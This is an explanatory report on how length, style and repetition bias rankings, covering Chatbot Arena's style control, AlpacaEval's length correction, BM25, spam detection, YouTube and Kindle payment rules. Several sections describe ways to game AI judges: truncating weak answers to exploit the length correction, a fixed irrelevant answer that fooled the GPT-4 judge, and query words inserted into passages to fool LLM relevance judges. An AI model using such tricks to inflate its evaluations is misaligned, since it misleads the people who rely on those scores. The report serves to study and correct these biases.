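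In 2025, Chen and colleagues extended the correction to emojis and tone, using a Gemini model to sort answers into five levels of tone from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. But when a single formula included all the features, tone and emojis mattered far less than length. The coefficient was 0.0285 for a very positive tone, −0.0428 for a negative one and close to zero for emojis.

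When Chen and colleagues controlled for style, tone and emojis, Grok-3 and Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental fell in the ranking, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. The Llama entry was already controversial because it wasn't the model Meta had released. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's organisers as saying that Meta should have made clearer that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The organisers published more than 2,000 of the Llama entry's contests and added the released version as a separate entry.

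This is one of the clearest leaderboard cases of a company shaping a model to raise its score. Some of the customisation may still have made the answers better, since people often prefer an answer for good reasons. The model's fall under style control indicates only that part of its original rank came from length, formatting and tone.

Voters elsewhere also tend to choose longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that collects votes from people during ordinary chats. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20 percent of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67 percent. Correcting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

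Style control is now the default view of Arena's text leaderboard, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, which recorded the ranking of 28 October 2026. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. The search leaderboard returned to the plain Bradley-Terry model as its default in August 2025 because style affected search votes differently, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. A length coefficient estimated on one kind of task may therefore be wrong for another.

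The organisers have since used the same technique on other biases. In May 2026 they began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site had converted into contests. In these contests, voters favoured the answer on the left, and models did better when the earlier part of the conversation came from their own company. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias.

### The dispute over private testing

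Style control can't correct for a company that enters many versions of a model and publishes only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported this practice after examining about 2 million contests involving 243 models. It counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, 10 from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories.

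Each score depends on a limited number of votes, so chance has usually raised the highest of several scores. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 the first time and 1,069 the second, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly pointed out that the identical models' margins of error overlap, so their scores don't really differ. With margins of about 21 points each, two copies of one model would differ by 17 points or more in roughly a quarter of such tests. But the overlap doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can choose the higher of two noisy scores still gains an advantage.

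The paper is unreliable on how much it benefits. It puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Both figures come from a simulation, and LMArena objected that the spread of scores in it was arbitrary. LMArena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

A rough calculation supports a figure closer to the lower one. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a margin of error of 21 points, the best score would on average be about 21 points too high. More votes per version would reduce this error, and, as the organisers said, it disappears once a model has collected enough new votes after its release.

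The gain lasts if the versions really differ. LMArena argued that testing several versions is a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. But a company that chooses among 27 versions by their votes is also selecting for the length and tone that voters like. Style control should remove some of that advantage, so the problems of version selection and style bias are more closely related than they seemed in the dispute.

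Singh and colleagues also found that training on the site's data raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but had limited benefits for other tasks. The organisers replied that this is weak evidence about human votes, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the organisers were defending their own site.

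The researchers wanted Arena to publish every private score and limit the number of versions a company can test, perhaps to three at a time. The current policy, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, includes neither measure. It lets any company test several versions, subject to capacity, and lists only models that are available to the public. Since September 2025 the site has marked the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. The new votes correct for scores that were high by luck, but companies can still use private testing to find a style that voters like.

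### AlpacaEval and the length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval was a cheaper alternative to human voting. It sent 805 instructions to the chatbot under test and to a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, then estimated the probability that the chatbot's answer was better. The chatbot's win rate was the average of these probabilities.

The judge liked long answers, so Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a formula to its verdicts with three terms:

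log-odds of winning = model + φ × tanh(d) + instruction

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The model term measures how good the chatbot is compared with the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The length difference, d, is in standard deviations. Tanh makes extra length count for less and less, so one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and three count as 0.995. The coefficient φ is the strength of the length effect for that chatbot.

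The win-rate correction sets the length term to zero, recalculates the probability of a win for each instruction, and averages the results. Suppose a chatbot has a model term of −0.4, a φ of 1 and an instruction term of zero, and writes answers one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Its length term is 0.76, so its log-odds of winning are −0.4 + 0.76 = 0.36, which is a win rate of 59 percent. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.4 and the win rate is 40 percent.

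Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models either to be as concise as possible while including all the necessary information, or to give as much detail as possible. These are the win rates, in percent:

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Normal: raw | Normal: corrected | Detailed: raw | Detailed: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
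| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |

One line in the prompt could move GPT-4 Turbo's win rate by 41 points before the length correction and by less than 10 after it. The correction almost eliminated this effect for Mixtral, but Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points from writing in detail, compared with 15 before. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the effect grew slightly in percentage points but shrank relative to its scores.

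Some of the remaining gap may be deserved. A model that tries to be brief can leave out something useful despite the instruction, and a good correction should still penalise that omission.

The correction also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena did not correct for length at the time, so the result suggests that the AI judge favored longer answers more than human voters did. It can't show that the corrected scores were free of length bias, because the human votes were also biased toward length.

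After the correction for length, an older GPT-4 with short answers rose 20 places on the leaderboard. Some open models fell eight places, including one that generated 16 answers to each instruction and submitted the best. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with developers of open models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers, though they had no direct evidence.

### Ways to game the corrected score

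A length correction can create a new way to cheat. If a developer cuts a chatbot's weak answers to a few characters and leaves its best ones unchanged, the short answers all lose, and the formula attributes the losses to their length. The correction then sets the length term to zero, which makes the chatbot look far better than it is.

Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers. The raw win rate was 3.7 percent, and a simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9 percent. They then added a penalty on large values of φ, which was a big improvement, but the corrected rate of 12.2 percent was still more than three times the raw one.

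The trick works because each chatbot has its own φ, which its developer can influence. On Arena, all models share one length coefficient and the votes come from contests among hundreds of models, so a single company would find it much harder to shift the coefficient.

Later that year, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, entered a fake chatbot that gave every instruction the same irrelevant answer, designed to confuse the judge. Its raw win rate was 76.9 percent, and the length correction raised this to 86.5 percent because the answer was short. The best verified model at the time had a corrected win rate of 57.5 percent. The error came mainly from the judge, but the length correction increased it.

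Both studies are now dated, since the judge they used was a GPT-4 model from November 2023. Researchers still use the corrected win rate in experiments, as *One Bias After Another* did this year. Arena's human-vote rankings of current models apply the same idea through style control. Arena has also added rankings that depend less on which answer people prefer. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, uses signs from real tasks, such as whether people downloaded the files a model produced or had to correct it.

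According to its *Product Changelog*, Arena launched AutoEvals in July 2026, which rank models using reward models built from the site's votes. A reward model trained on raw votes would also learn the voters' preference for length, so correcting the human leaderboard isn't enough to correct an automatic one built on the same data.

### Watch time and the length of videos

Video platforms often rank by predicted watch time, which favours long videos. A viewer who loves a 30-second clip watches for only 30 seconds unless they replay it, while a bored viewer may watch a minute and a half of a ten-minute video before leaving.

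Replacing watch time with the share of the video that people watch favours short videos, because far more people will finish 30 seconds than ten minutes. It is better to compare each video with others of about the same length.

Suppose ten recent views of 30-second clips lasted 3, 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 20, 22, 25 and 30 seconds. Ten views of ten-minute videos lasted 20, 40, 60, 80, 120, 150, 200, 280, 400 and 600 seconds. The platform must rank four new videos for one user. For each new video, the last column gives the percentage of earlier views of videos of similar length that were shorter than its predicted watch time.

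| Video | Length | Predicted watch time | Share watched | Beats similar videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 seconds | 27 seconds | 90% | 90% |
| B | 30 seconds | 18 seconds | 60% | 60% |
| C | 10 minutes | 90 seconds | 15% | 40% |
| D | 10 minutes | 300 seconds | 50% | 80% |

Ranking by watch time gives the order D, C, A, B, which puts a video that most people would abandon above a clip they would nearly finish. Ranking by share watched gives A, B, D, C, which puts a middling clip above a ten-minute video that keeps people watching unusually well. Ranking by comparison with similar videos gives A, D, B, C, which seems closest to what the user would enjoy.

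Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022) used this kind of comparison in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, and tested it on the Chinese video app Kuaishou. They were concerned that when a feed favours long videos and shows them more often, the next prediction model trains on data full of them and may come to favour them even more.

The method sorts past views into groups by video length and replaces each watch time with its rank within the group. A model learns to predict that rank from the user and the video. The method then converts the predicted rank back into seconds, using the watch times in the video's group.

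Because of that last step, the method leaves long videos with some of their advantage. In the example, converting the ranks back into seconds would restore the order D, C, A, B. Zhan and colleagues intended this, because they regarded the effect of length on watch time as natural and wanted to remove only the distortion caused by how the feed selected videos. A platform that wants to stop rewarding length itself has to rank videos by the comparison with similar videos, without converting the ranks back into seconds.

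The groups also need the right width. If they are too narrow, each contains few views and the ranks are unreliable. Dubois and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to correct AlpacaEval by averaging two win rates, one for answers longer than the baseline's and one for shorter answers. The truncation trick then gained 40.8 points, because a few answers could determine a group's win rate. If the groups are too wide, the longest videos in each still have an advantage over the shortest.

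Comparing videos only with others of similar length can also hide common padding. If most ten-minute videos contain six minutes of filler, viewers will leave most of them early, and a padded video will look normal for its group. Changing the ranking also doesn't remove other reasons creators may have to reach a particular length, such as payment rules that depend on it.

### Can the correction remove real merit?

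The main objection to all these methods is that they can take away credit that longer content has earned, as LMSYS acknowledged in 2024. A chatbot that explains its reasoning step by step may give an answer that is both longer and better, and the formula can't separate the effect of length on the vote from the effect of quality.

The objection is serious because the published coefficient would look the same even if voters had no length bias. Suppose voters care only about whether an answer includes an explanation, which adds 0.24 to its log-odds of winning and also makes it one unit longer. If the formula includes length but not explanations, the length coefficient will be about 0.24. A chatbot that always explains its answers would then lose about 41 points of the lead it had earned over rivals that never do.

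The correction could also be too small. If chatbots ramble when they don't know the answer, long answers will often be bad ones, and the effect of length estimated from votes will be smaller than the advantage a chatbot gets from padding.

An experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues suggests that Arena's correction may be too large. When raters compared two versions of an answer that differed mainly in length, they chose the longer one only about a third of the time. If Arena's voters are similar, much of longer answers' advantage there may come from their content. But the experiment used different raters and questions, and visitors voting for fun may be more easily impressed by length than paid raters.

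Scale AI found that its users preferred answers that took longer to arrive, possibly because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. Correcting for loading time moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering from second place to seventh. But Scale AI also found that Claude's reasoning versions did better than the ordinary ones on difficult prompts. Some of the delay was therefore time spent producing a better answer, so subtracting the delay's whole effect penalises the model for reasoning that improved its answers.

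Video has the same problem. In the example, comparing each video with similar ones ranks 27 seconds of a good clip above five minutes of a good lecture. That is fair if both deserve an equal chance to be seen, but a viewer may well get more out of the lecture.

The disagreement is partly about what the score is for. Someone choosing a chatbot will get its answers at the length it writes them, so the uncorrected ranking may be a better guide to how much they will like it. A developer who wants to know whether a new model is more capable has better reason to use the corrected ranking. When a model's two ranks are far apart, as with GPT-4o-mini's sixth and eleventh places, its position depends on how much credit one thinks it deserves for length and formatting.

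Correcting for part of the length effect would be more accurate than removing all of it or none, but it needs an experiment. If researchers padded a random sample of answers without adding information and found that this raised the log-odds of winning by 0.10 per unit of length, the organisers could subtract that amount and leave the other 0.14 in the score. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. The estimate would need updating as voters got used to padding, and each kind of task would need its own, since Arena has already found that style affects votes differently in search.

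## Studies of web pages built for search rankings

Search engines had to correct for length and repetition long before chatbot leaderboards did. The simplest text ranking counts how often the query's words appear on each page, which rewards pages that repeat those words. It also favours long pages. *Pivoted Document Length Normalization* (Singhal, Buckley and Mitra, 1996) explains that long documents use the same words repeatedly, and that they match more queries because they contain more different words.

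Website owners exploited both advantages through keyword stuffing, which means adding search words to a page to raise its ranking. Some pasted in popular words unrelated to the page, and others repeated the page's own text several times.

### How BM25 limits the gain from repetition

BM25 is a ranking formula that grew out of work by Stephen Robertson, Karen Spärck Jones and others in the 1970s and 1980s. It gives a page a score for each word in the query and adds the scores up:

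score for one word = IDF × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L/A))

Here f is the number of times the word appears on the page, L is the page's length and A is the average length of all pages. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is larger for rarer words and equals log((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of pages and n is the number that contain the word.

The saturation parameter, k₁, controls how quickly repetition stops paying. At k₁ = 0, only the word's presence counts, and higher values let further repetitions add more. The length parameter, b, runs from 0 (no adjustment for length) to 1 (full adjustment). Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, use the common settings of k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75, which give these results for a page of average length:

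| Times the word appears | Score (as a multiple of IDF) | Added by the latest repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 1.57 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.96 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 2.08 | 0.006 |

The twentieth repetition adds less than a hundredth of what the first appearance did, and the score can't rise above 2.2 however many repetitions there are. In a plain count, the twentieth would add as much as the first.

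The length parameter, b, penalizes padding. Suppose a page of average length contains the query word three times and scores 1.57. If the owner doubles its length with unrelated text, the score falls to 1.29. If the owner instead doubles it by pasting in a second copy of the page, the score rises slightly, to 1.63. The second copy would not change the score if b were 1, and would raise it to 1.83 if b were 0.

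BM25 is much weaker against a page stuffed with many different words. If the query has a second, equally rare word, mentioning it once adds about as much to the page's score as repeating the first word nineteen more times. The formula also doesn't measure whether the words form a sensible sentence.

### How much to penalise long documents

Singhal and colleagues tested whether search systems were penalising long documents by the right amount. They sorted 741,856 documents by length into groups of about a thousand. For 50 queries, they counted how many of the documents judged relevant by people, and how many of the top thousand search results, came from each group.

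The standard method at the time, cosine normalisation, divided a document's score by a factor that grew with its length. It retrieved short documents more often than they were relevant and long ones less often, so the penalty for length was too harsh. The two curves crossed at a length where the penalty was about right, which the researchers called the pivot. They then made the penalty less steep on both sides of it:

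new factor = (1 − slope) × pivot + slope × old factor

With a slope of 0.75 and a pivot of 13.36, a long document's factor of 20 falls to 18.3, which raises its score by 9 percent. A short document's factor of 8 rises to 9.3, which lowers its score by 14 percent. This change improved average precision, a measure of how near the top relevant documents appear, by 11.7 percent. A slope chosen on a different set of 150 queries improved it by 10.7 percent. BM25's adjustment for length has the same form, with b as the slope.

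Unlike the leaderboard operators who correct for length, Singhal and colleagues could measure merit separately, using relevance judgments. But a long document has more chances to contain something relevant, and a reader still has to find it. The new formula also retrieved far too many documents of more than 20,000 bytes, over six times the average length. The collection included material such as newspaper articles, whose writers weren't trying to rank in a search engine, and the link between length and relevance can change once writers respond to the formula.

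### Detecting spam by compressing it

By 2004 many writers were shaping web pages to rank higher in search results. In *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006) took a random sample of 17,168 English pages from a crawl by Microsoft's search engine and labelled each one by hand. They classed 13.8 percent as spam, meaning pages built to rank higher without being more useful to visitors. The true share was probably higher, because the crawler had already filtered out some spam.

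Longer pages were more likely to be spam, but word count alone was a poor test because most pages in almost every length range were legitimate. A long title was a stronger sign of spam. Pages with at least 24 words in the title were more likely to be spam than not, but they made up only 1.2 percent of all pages.

Compression was the best single test for spam. A program such as gzip shrinks a file by replacing repeated text with a short reference to an earlier appearance. The compression ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size, and a typical page had a ratio of 2.1. Pasting in a second copy of the text could roughly double the ratio, because the copy would add almost nothing to the compressed size. Of the sampled pages with a ratio of at least 4.0, 70 percent were spam.

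However, only about 1.5 percent of all pages had a ratio of 4.2 or more. Of those, 72 percent were spam, so removing them all would catch roughly 8 percent of spam.

The team also calculated how common each page's three-word sequences were across the crawl. Spam was more frequent among pages full of very common sequences, which were often repetitive, and among pages full of very rare ones, which were often strings of random words.

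Combining these and other signals worked far better than any one of them:

| Method | Share of spam caught | Share of flagged pages that were spam |
|---|---|---|
| Compression ratio alone | 27.9% | 64% |
| One decision tree using all signals | 82.1% | 84.2% |
| Ten decision trees voting, each trained to focus on earlier mistakes | 86.2% | 91.1% |

The best version wrongly flagged 199 of the 14,804 legitimate pages. These figures are for spam whose makers had not seen the test. Language models have made it easy for a spammer who knows about the compression ratio to reword each copy instead of pasting it. The reworded lists that fooled early AI judges would probably pass a compression check too.

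### Product reviews on Google and Bing

Later spam is harder to tell from ordinary content. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) examined the top 20 results for 7,392 searches such as "best headphones" and "best anvils". The researchers repeated the searches from August 2022 to September 2023 on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which shows Google's results. For comparison, they also ran them on ChatNoir, a research search engine that uses BM25 to rank a fixed collection of 200 million popular pages.

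They looked especially at affiliate links, which pay the page's owner a commission when a reader clicks through or buys the product. Two of the researchers also classified the most common websites by hand.

| Source | Pages with affiliate links | Most common sites classed as spam |
|---|---|---|
| Startpage (Google) | 29% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 31% |
| ChatNoir (BM25) | 18% | 3% |
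| The fixed collection as a whole | 2.35% | – |

Hardly anyone builds pages to rank on ChatNoir, a research engine, and it also returned fewer reviews of any kind. Its lower figures therefore aren't evidence that BM25 is harder to game.

Pages nearer the top were longer on average. The correlation between rank and the average length of pages at that rank was −0.98, where rank 1 is best, but averaging thousands of pages at each rank removes nearly all the variation between them. When Bevendorff and colleagues tried to predict rank from length, the fitted line was almost flat, so the length of an individual page is a poor guide to its rank.

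They also describe the top pages as more repetitive. One of their measures is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. This ratio falls as a text gets longer because common words recur, so some of the apparent repetition may just be due to length. The researchers found little old-style keyword stuffing, and the top pages reused the keywords from their headings in the text below less often than the other pages did.

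Over the year, Google's changes to its ranking formula removed some spam sites, but affiliate pages slowly returned between updates. Bing started with worse results and improved more. The number of affiliate links on its most link-heavy results (the 95th percentile) fell by almost 70 percent between February and August 2023. Google's results had also improved somewhat by the end, so the study gives only limited support to the complaint in its title.

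### What the rankings can't reveal

Google and Bing keep their formulas secret, so a correlation between length and rank has several possible explanations. The formulas may rank longer pages higher because of their length, or because of something long pages tend to have, such as links from other sites. Readers may prefer longer reviews. Or the companies that spend most on search rankings may commission longer articles. A study that collects search results can't distinguish between these explanations. Looking only at the top 20 results also creates the same selection problem as studying only the posts a feed shows.

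The quality of the pages is also uncertain. Bevendorff and colleagues judged it by signs such as affiliate links and simple vocabulary, and didn't ask anyone whether a review had helped them choose a product. But a site that tests products carefully may pay for the testing with affiliate links, and plain words can make a review better. Classifying sites by hand was difficult too, and most of the disagreements the researchers describe were over whether a site was a magazine, a review farm or spam.

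Search companies have better data, but their relevance ratings are proxies too, and language models increasingly supply them.

### Do query words fool AI relevance judges?

An AI relevance judge grades how well a passage answers a query. Researchers use these grades to evaluate search engines and can also train ranking systems on them. If the judge overrates passages stuffed with keywords, a search engine trained on its grades could overrate them too.

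*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nonsense passages, each made of 100 random words with a search query inserted among them. The models graded each passage's relevance from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). With a basic prompt, GPT-4 gave about 26 percent of the passages a 3. More detailed prompts reduced this error, and the newer GPT-4o largely avoided it.

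Inserting the query into real but irrelevant passages fooled the models more often, though usually only into giving a score of 1. Making the nonsense longer, up to 400 words, had no consistent effect, except that GPT-4 made more mistakes.

The basic prompt agreed well with human graders but did badly on the stuffed passages. Ordinary test collections contain few such passages, so a judge can have a serious weakness and still get a high agreement score.

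In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of matching words and matching meaning separately. They added one sentence to the start of irrelevant passages and had four small open models grade them. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version of the sentence answered the question without using "goldfish" or "grow", another used both words without answering it, and a third was just the query.

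Google's Gemma gave the top grade to most passages that began with the query, while Mistral and Qwen mostly did not. Passages with the real answer usually got a 1 or a 2. A 2 seems fair for an irrelevant passage with one useful sentence, though Yu and colleagues interpret these grades as a failure to recognise meaning. Gemma's rating of a repeated question above an answer is stronger evidence of such a failure.

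They also tested length by having another model shorten or expand passages while keeping the meaning. Shortening lowered the grades from all four judges, though the drop isn't all bias, because a summary may lose a detail that the searcher needed. Expansion could lower the grades of highly relevant passages, but it raised the grades of passages that had started low, so padding looks worthwhile for a weak page.

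Saha and colleagues reached a different conclusion about query words. They took irrelevant Wikipedia articles that search systems had ranked in the top 100 and compared each article's BM25 score with the probability of relevance that Llama 3.1-8B gave it. The correlations were only 0.26 and 0.28, which they regard as evidence against a strong effect of query words. But nearly all articles ranked that highly probably contain the query's words, which leaves little variation, so inserting the words into a passage is a more direct test.

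Llama wrongly accepted about 70 percent of those articles, while GPT-4.1-mini accepted only 20 to 22 percent. More capable models were more resistant in these experiments, but none of the three teams tested a leading 2026 model.

### Pages written for AI answer engines

AI answer engines such as ChatGPT's search mode and Perplexity find web pages, write an answer from them and cite a few. Publishers want their pages to be cited, although few people click on the citations. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) cites an analysis of 68,879 Google searches in which 1 percent of people who saw an AI summary clicked on a source it cited, while 15 percent of those who saw no summary clicked on an ordinary result.

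An industry called generative engine optimisation now advises websites on how to get cited by AI chatbots. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) tested some of this advice on 468,037 citations from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, collected over 90 days. The main set of questions was about home internet service in the United States. The study compared pages across different websites, then pages on the same website, which removes the advantage of belonging to a popular site.

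| Feature of the page | Difference in citations across websites | Difference within a website |
|---|---|---|
| Block of frequently asked questions | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Machine-readable labels (schema.org) | +7.5% | −5.3% |

None of the differences within websites was statistically significant. Popular sites use these features more, so in a comparison across sites, the effect of popularity can look like an effect of the features. Popularity could also explain the link between length and rank in product reviews.

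Within a website, a page one standard deviation longer had 0.9 percent more citations, which was indistinguishable from no effect. A page whose best paragraph was one standard deviation closer in meaning to one of the questions had 15.5 percent more. The length estimate compares pages with equally close matches, so it excludes any benefit a longer page gets from having more paragraphs that might match a question. Adding paragraphs that answer more questions could therefore still help, though filler apparently doesn't. Extra text can also do harm, since *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* lists pages being cut short among the reasons that engines fail to cite them.

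The evidence on keyword stuffing is less direct. Pages had 9.1 percent more citations for each standard deviation increase in the words they shared with the questions, but that measure counts each different word once, so it can't show whether repetition helps. ChatGPT also rewrites each question into new searches every time, whose exact wording a publisher can't know. Liu and Xu (2026) found in *Think Before Writing* that a page's overall structure and content affected citations more than changes to individual words.

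Liu and Xu report that redesigning pages in this way consistently made them more visible in answers. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), however, found in *C-SEO Bench* that most rewriting methods had little effect across six kinds of content. They gave language models sets of documents, rewrote some to sound more authoritative or include more statistics, and checked whether the models cited those documents earlier. Moving a document up the list that the model received helped much more.

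The two studies may partly disagree because they measured success differently. Liu and Xu used a benchmark called GEO-Bench. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) explains that the benchmark's standard scores depend partly on how many words of the answer relate to a source. A page can therefore score higher when the answer spends more words on it, but forty words about a page won't necessarily attract more readers than ten.

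Puerto and colleagues also found that the gains shrank as more documents used the same method. Their measure makes this almost inevitable, because one document can move up the citation order only if another moves down.

Their experiment started after the search had finished, so it couldn't detect whether rewriting helps a page get found. Chen and Koudas found that getting retrieved by the search matters most. ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had retrieved, and retrieval explained 32 percent of the variation in citations within websites, while page features explained 2.8 percent. Ordinary search optimisation may not help much with retrieval, since the engines' searches rarely returned the same pages as Google or Bing.

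A page can gain or lose many citations over a few months without being edited, so a publisher would struggle to learn what works by changing a page and watching its citations. For ChatGPT, two fortnights two weeks apart shared 40 percent of the variation in citations within websites, while two fortnights ten weeks apart shared only 14 percent.

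## What creators did when platforms changed what they paid for or promoted

A platform's rule change is easier to study than an edit to one page because it affects thousands of creators on the same day. Researchers can then compare what those creators made before and after. Economists call this a natural experiment because the platform changes the conditions, as an experimenter would.

Content also changes for reasons unrelated to a platform's rules, so researchers compare the change among creators affected by a new rule with the change among creators who weren't. Suppose long videos rise from 10 to 16 percent of uploads among creators who carry advertisements, whom the rule affects, and from 10 to 11 percent among creators who don't. The first group would probably have gained about 1 point anyway, so the rule's estimated effect is 5 points. This method, called difference-in-differences,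 works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

Some rules have a threshold, such as a minimum length for earning more money. Comparing videos just above the threshold with those just below it can be misleading, because creators choose which side to be on. Someone who uploads a 10:05 video may care more about money than someone who stops at 9:50. But if videos start to cluster just above the threshold, that is good evidence that creators are responding to it.

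### YouTube's ten-minute threshold

YouTube used to allow one advertising break in a video shorter than ten minutes and any number in a longer one. In *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, Kerkhof (2021) studied what German creators did when this rule became widely known. The rule hadn't changed, but in November 2015 YouTube launched a new tool for placing breaks, which always displayed the option to add more. The old tool had shown a small box for this, and only on videos that were long enough.

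Kerkhof collected the upload histories of channels whose median video was shorter than ten minutes before the launch. The data cover 15,877 channels and about 1.35 million videos from January 2013 to January 2017. To identify the channels that carried advertisements, Kerkhof used software to check twenty random videos from each for ad breaks, and found at least one on 10,599 channels.

Before November 2015, the number of videos changed smoothly with length around the ten-minute mark. Afterwards, videos clustered just above it. The clustering was strong among channels whose videos had already been fairly close to ten minutes, and weak among those that made much shorter ones. The share of videos lasting ten to fourteen minutes rose only on channels with advertisements.

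Kerkhof also counted ad breaks in a smaller sample of 500 channels. In videos of ten minutes or more, the average rose from 0.86 breaks before the launch to 1.04 after it, and the share with more than one break rose from 17.7 to 20.7 percent. The true change may have been larger, because Kerkhof recorded the settings later, when creators could already have added breaks to old videos.

The main rival explanation is that YouTube's recommendation system also favoured long videos. Digiday's *Creators are making longer videos to cater to the YouTube algorithm* reports that the system had prioritised watch time since 2012. The comedian Cody Ko told Digiday that both the algorithm and the extra advertisements were reasons to make longer videos. His own videos had grown from six or seven minutes to between 12 and 16.

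A preference for watch time could explain a gradual increase in length, and it may explain why some creators went well past the ten-minute threshold. It doesn't explain why videos clustered just above that threshold only after the new tool appeared, or why channels without advertisements didn't do the same.

### Did viewers get worse videos?

Kerkhof examined whether creators changed their topics, but didn't measure whether an extra three minutes contained filler or useful material. A video counted as mainstream if it had a keyword from the top 1 percent by views in its category that month, and about 45 percent of videos did.

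Creators who chose to make longer videos may have differed in other ways, such as how much they cared about money, so Kerkhof compared channels by their typical video length before November 2015. A channel that usually made nine-minute videos could reach ten minutes more easily than one that made four-minute videos, and presumably neither had chosen its usual length with the rule in mind.

For each extra minute of usual video length, a channel was 2.9 percentage points more likely to start making noticeably more videos of ten to fourteen minutes, and 0.6 points less likely to upload a mainstream video. If usual length affected the choice of topic only by making extra ad breaks easier to get, being able to add breaks lowered the chance of uploading a mainstream video by 0.6 divided by 0.029, or about 20 percentage points. The published version of the paper, Kerkhof (2024), gives the same figure.

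Kerkhof's explanation is that viewers tolerate fewer advertisements when they can easily find similar videos elsewhere, so a channel with an unusual topic can show more of them than one covering the same popular topic as many others. Consistent with this, the creators also moved away from topics that many other channels covered, and more of their comments came from the same people.

The change in topics is less certain than the change in length. A direct comparison of channels that lengthened their videos with channels that didn't showed almost no difference in topics, so the result depends on using earlier video length to correct for creators' choices. The estimated change also became much smaller and statistically insignificant when Kerkhof counted only the top 0.5 percent of keywords as mainstream, but it grew with a 2 percent cutoff.

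Longer videos might also suit different topics, whether or not they carry more advertisements. Kerkhof found no link between length and mainstream content before November 2015, which is some evidence against this. But creators weren't yet stretching videos to reach ten minutes then, so the pattern may not hold for stretched videos.

The evidence on viewers' satisfaction is mixed. Likes fell by about 4 percentage points, from 91 percent of all likes and dislikes, though viewers may have disliked the ad breaks rather than the content. Views increased, but the estimated increase shrank by about a third and became less certain once Kerkhof allowed for each channel's own trend. YouTube also earns money from the ad breaks, so it may have promoted these videos more.

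The creators uploaded about two more videos a month, an increase of nearly half. Some of the extra time may have been filler, which would have made it easier to produce more videos as well as longer ones, but this is only speculation. Kerkhof does not conclude whether viewers were better off overall, because they got a wider range of topics but also more advertisements.

In 2020 YouTube lowered the minimum video length for mid-roll ads to eight minutes, which is still the rule in YouTube's *Manage mid-roll ad breaks in long videos*. Publishers welcomed the chance to stop stretching videos to qualify for the ads, according to Digiday's *YouTube’s lowered mid-roll ad requirement may lead to shorter videos from publishers*.

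The lower threshold removes the reason to stretch a nine-minute video, but more creators could now stretch a six-minute one, because it needs only two extra minutes instead of four. If Kerkhof's result is right, the cluster of videos just above ten minutes should have moved to just above eight, but Kerkhof's data end too early to check this.

### Payment per page on Kindle Unlimited

Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's e-book subscription service, pays self-published authors from a shared fund. Until July 2015, an author earned a fixed fee whenever a subscriber read at least 10 percent of a borrowed book. A short story therefore earned the same as a 500-page novel, according to the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation. Some writers responded by publishing excerpts, very short works and single chapters as separate books.

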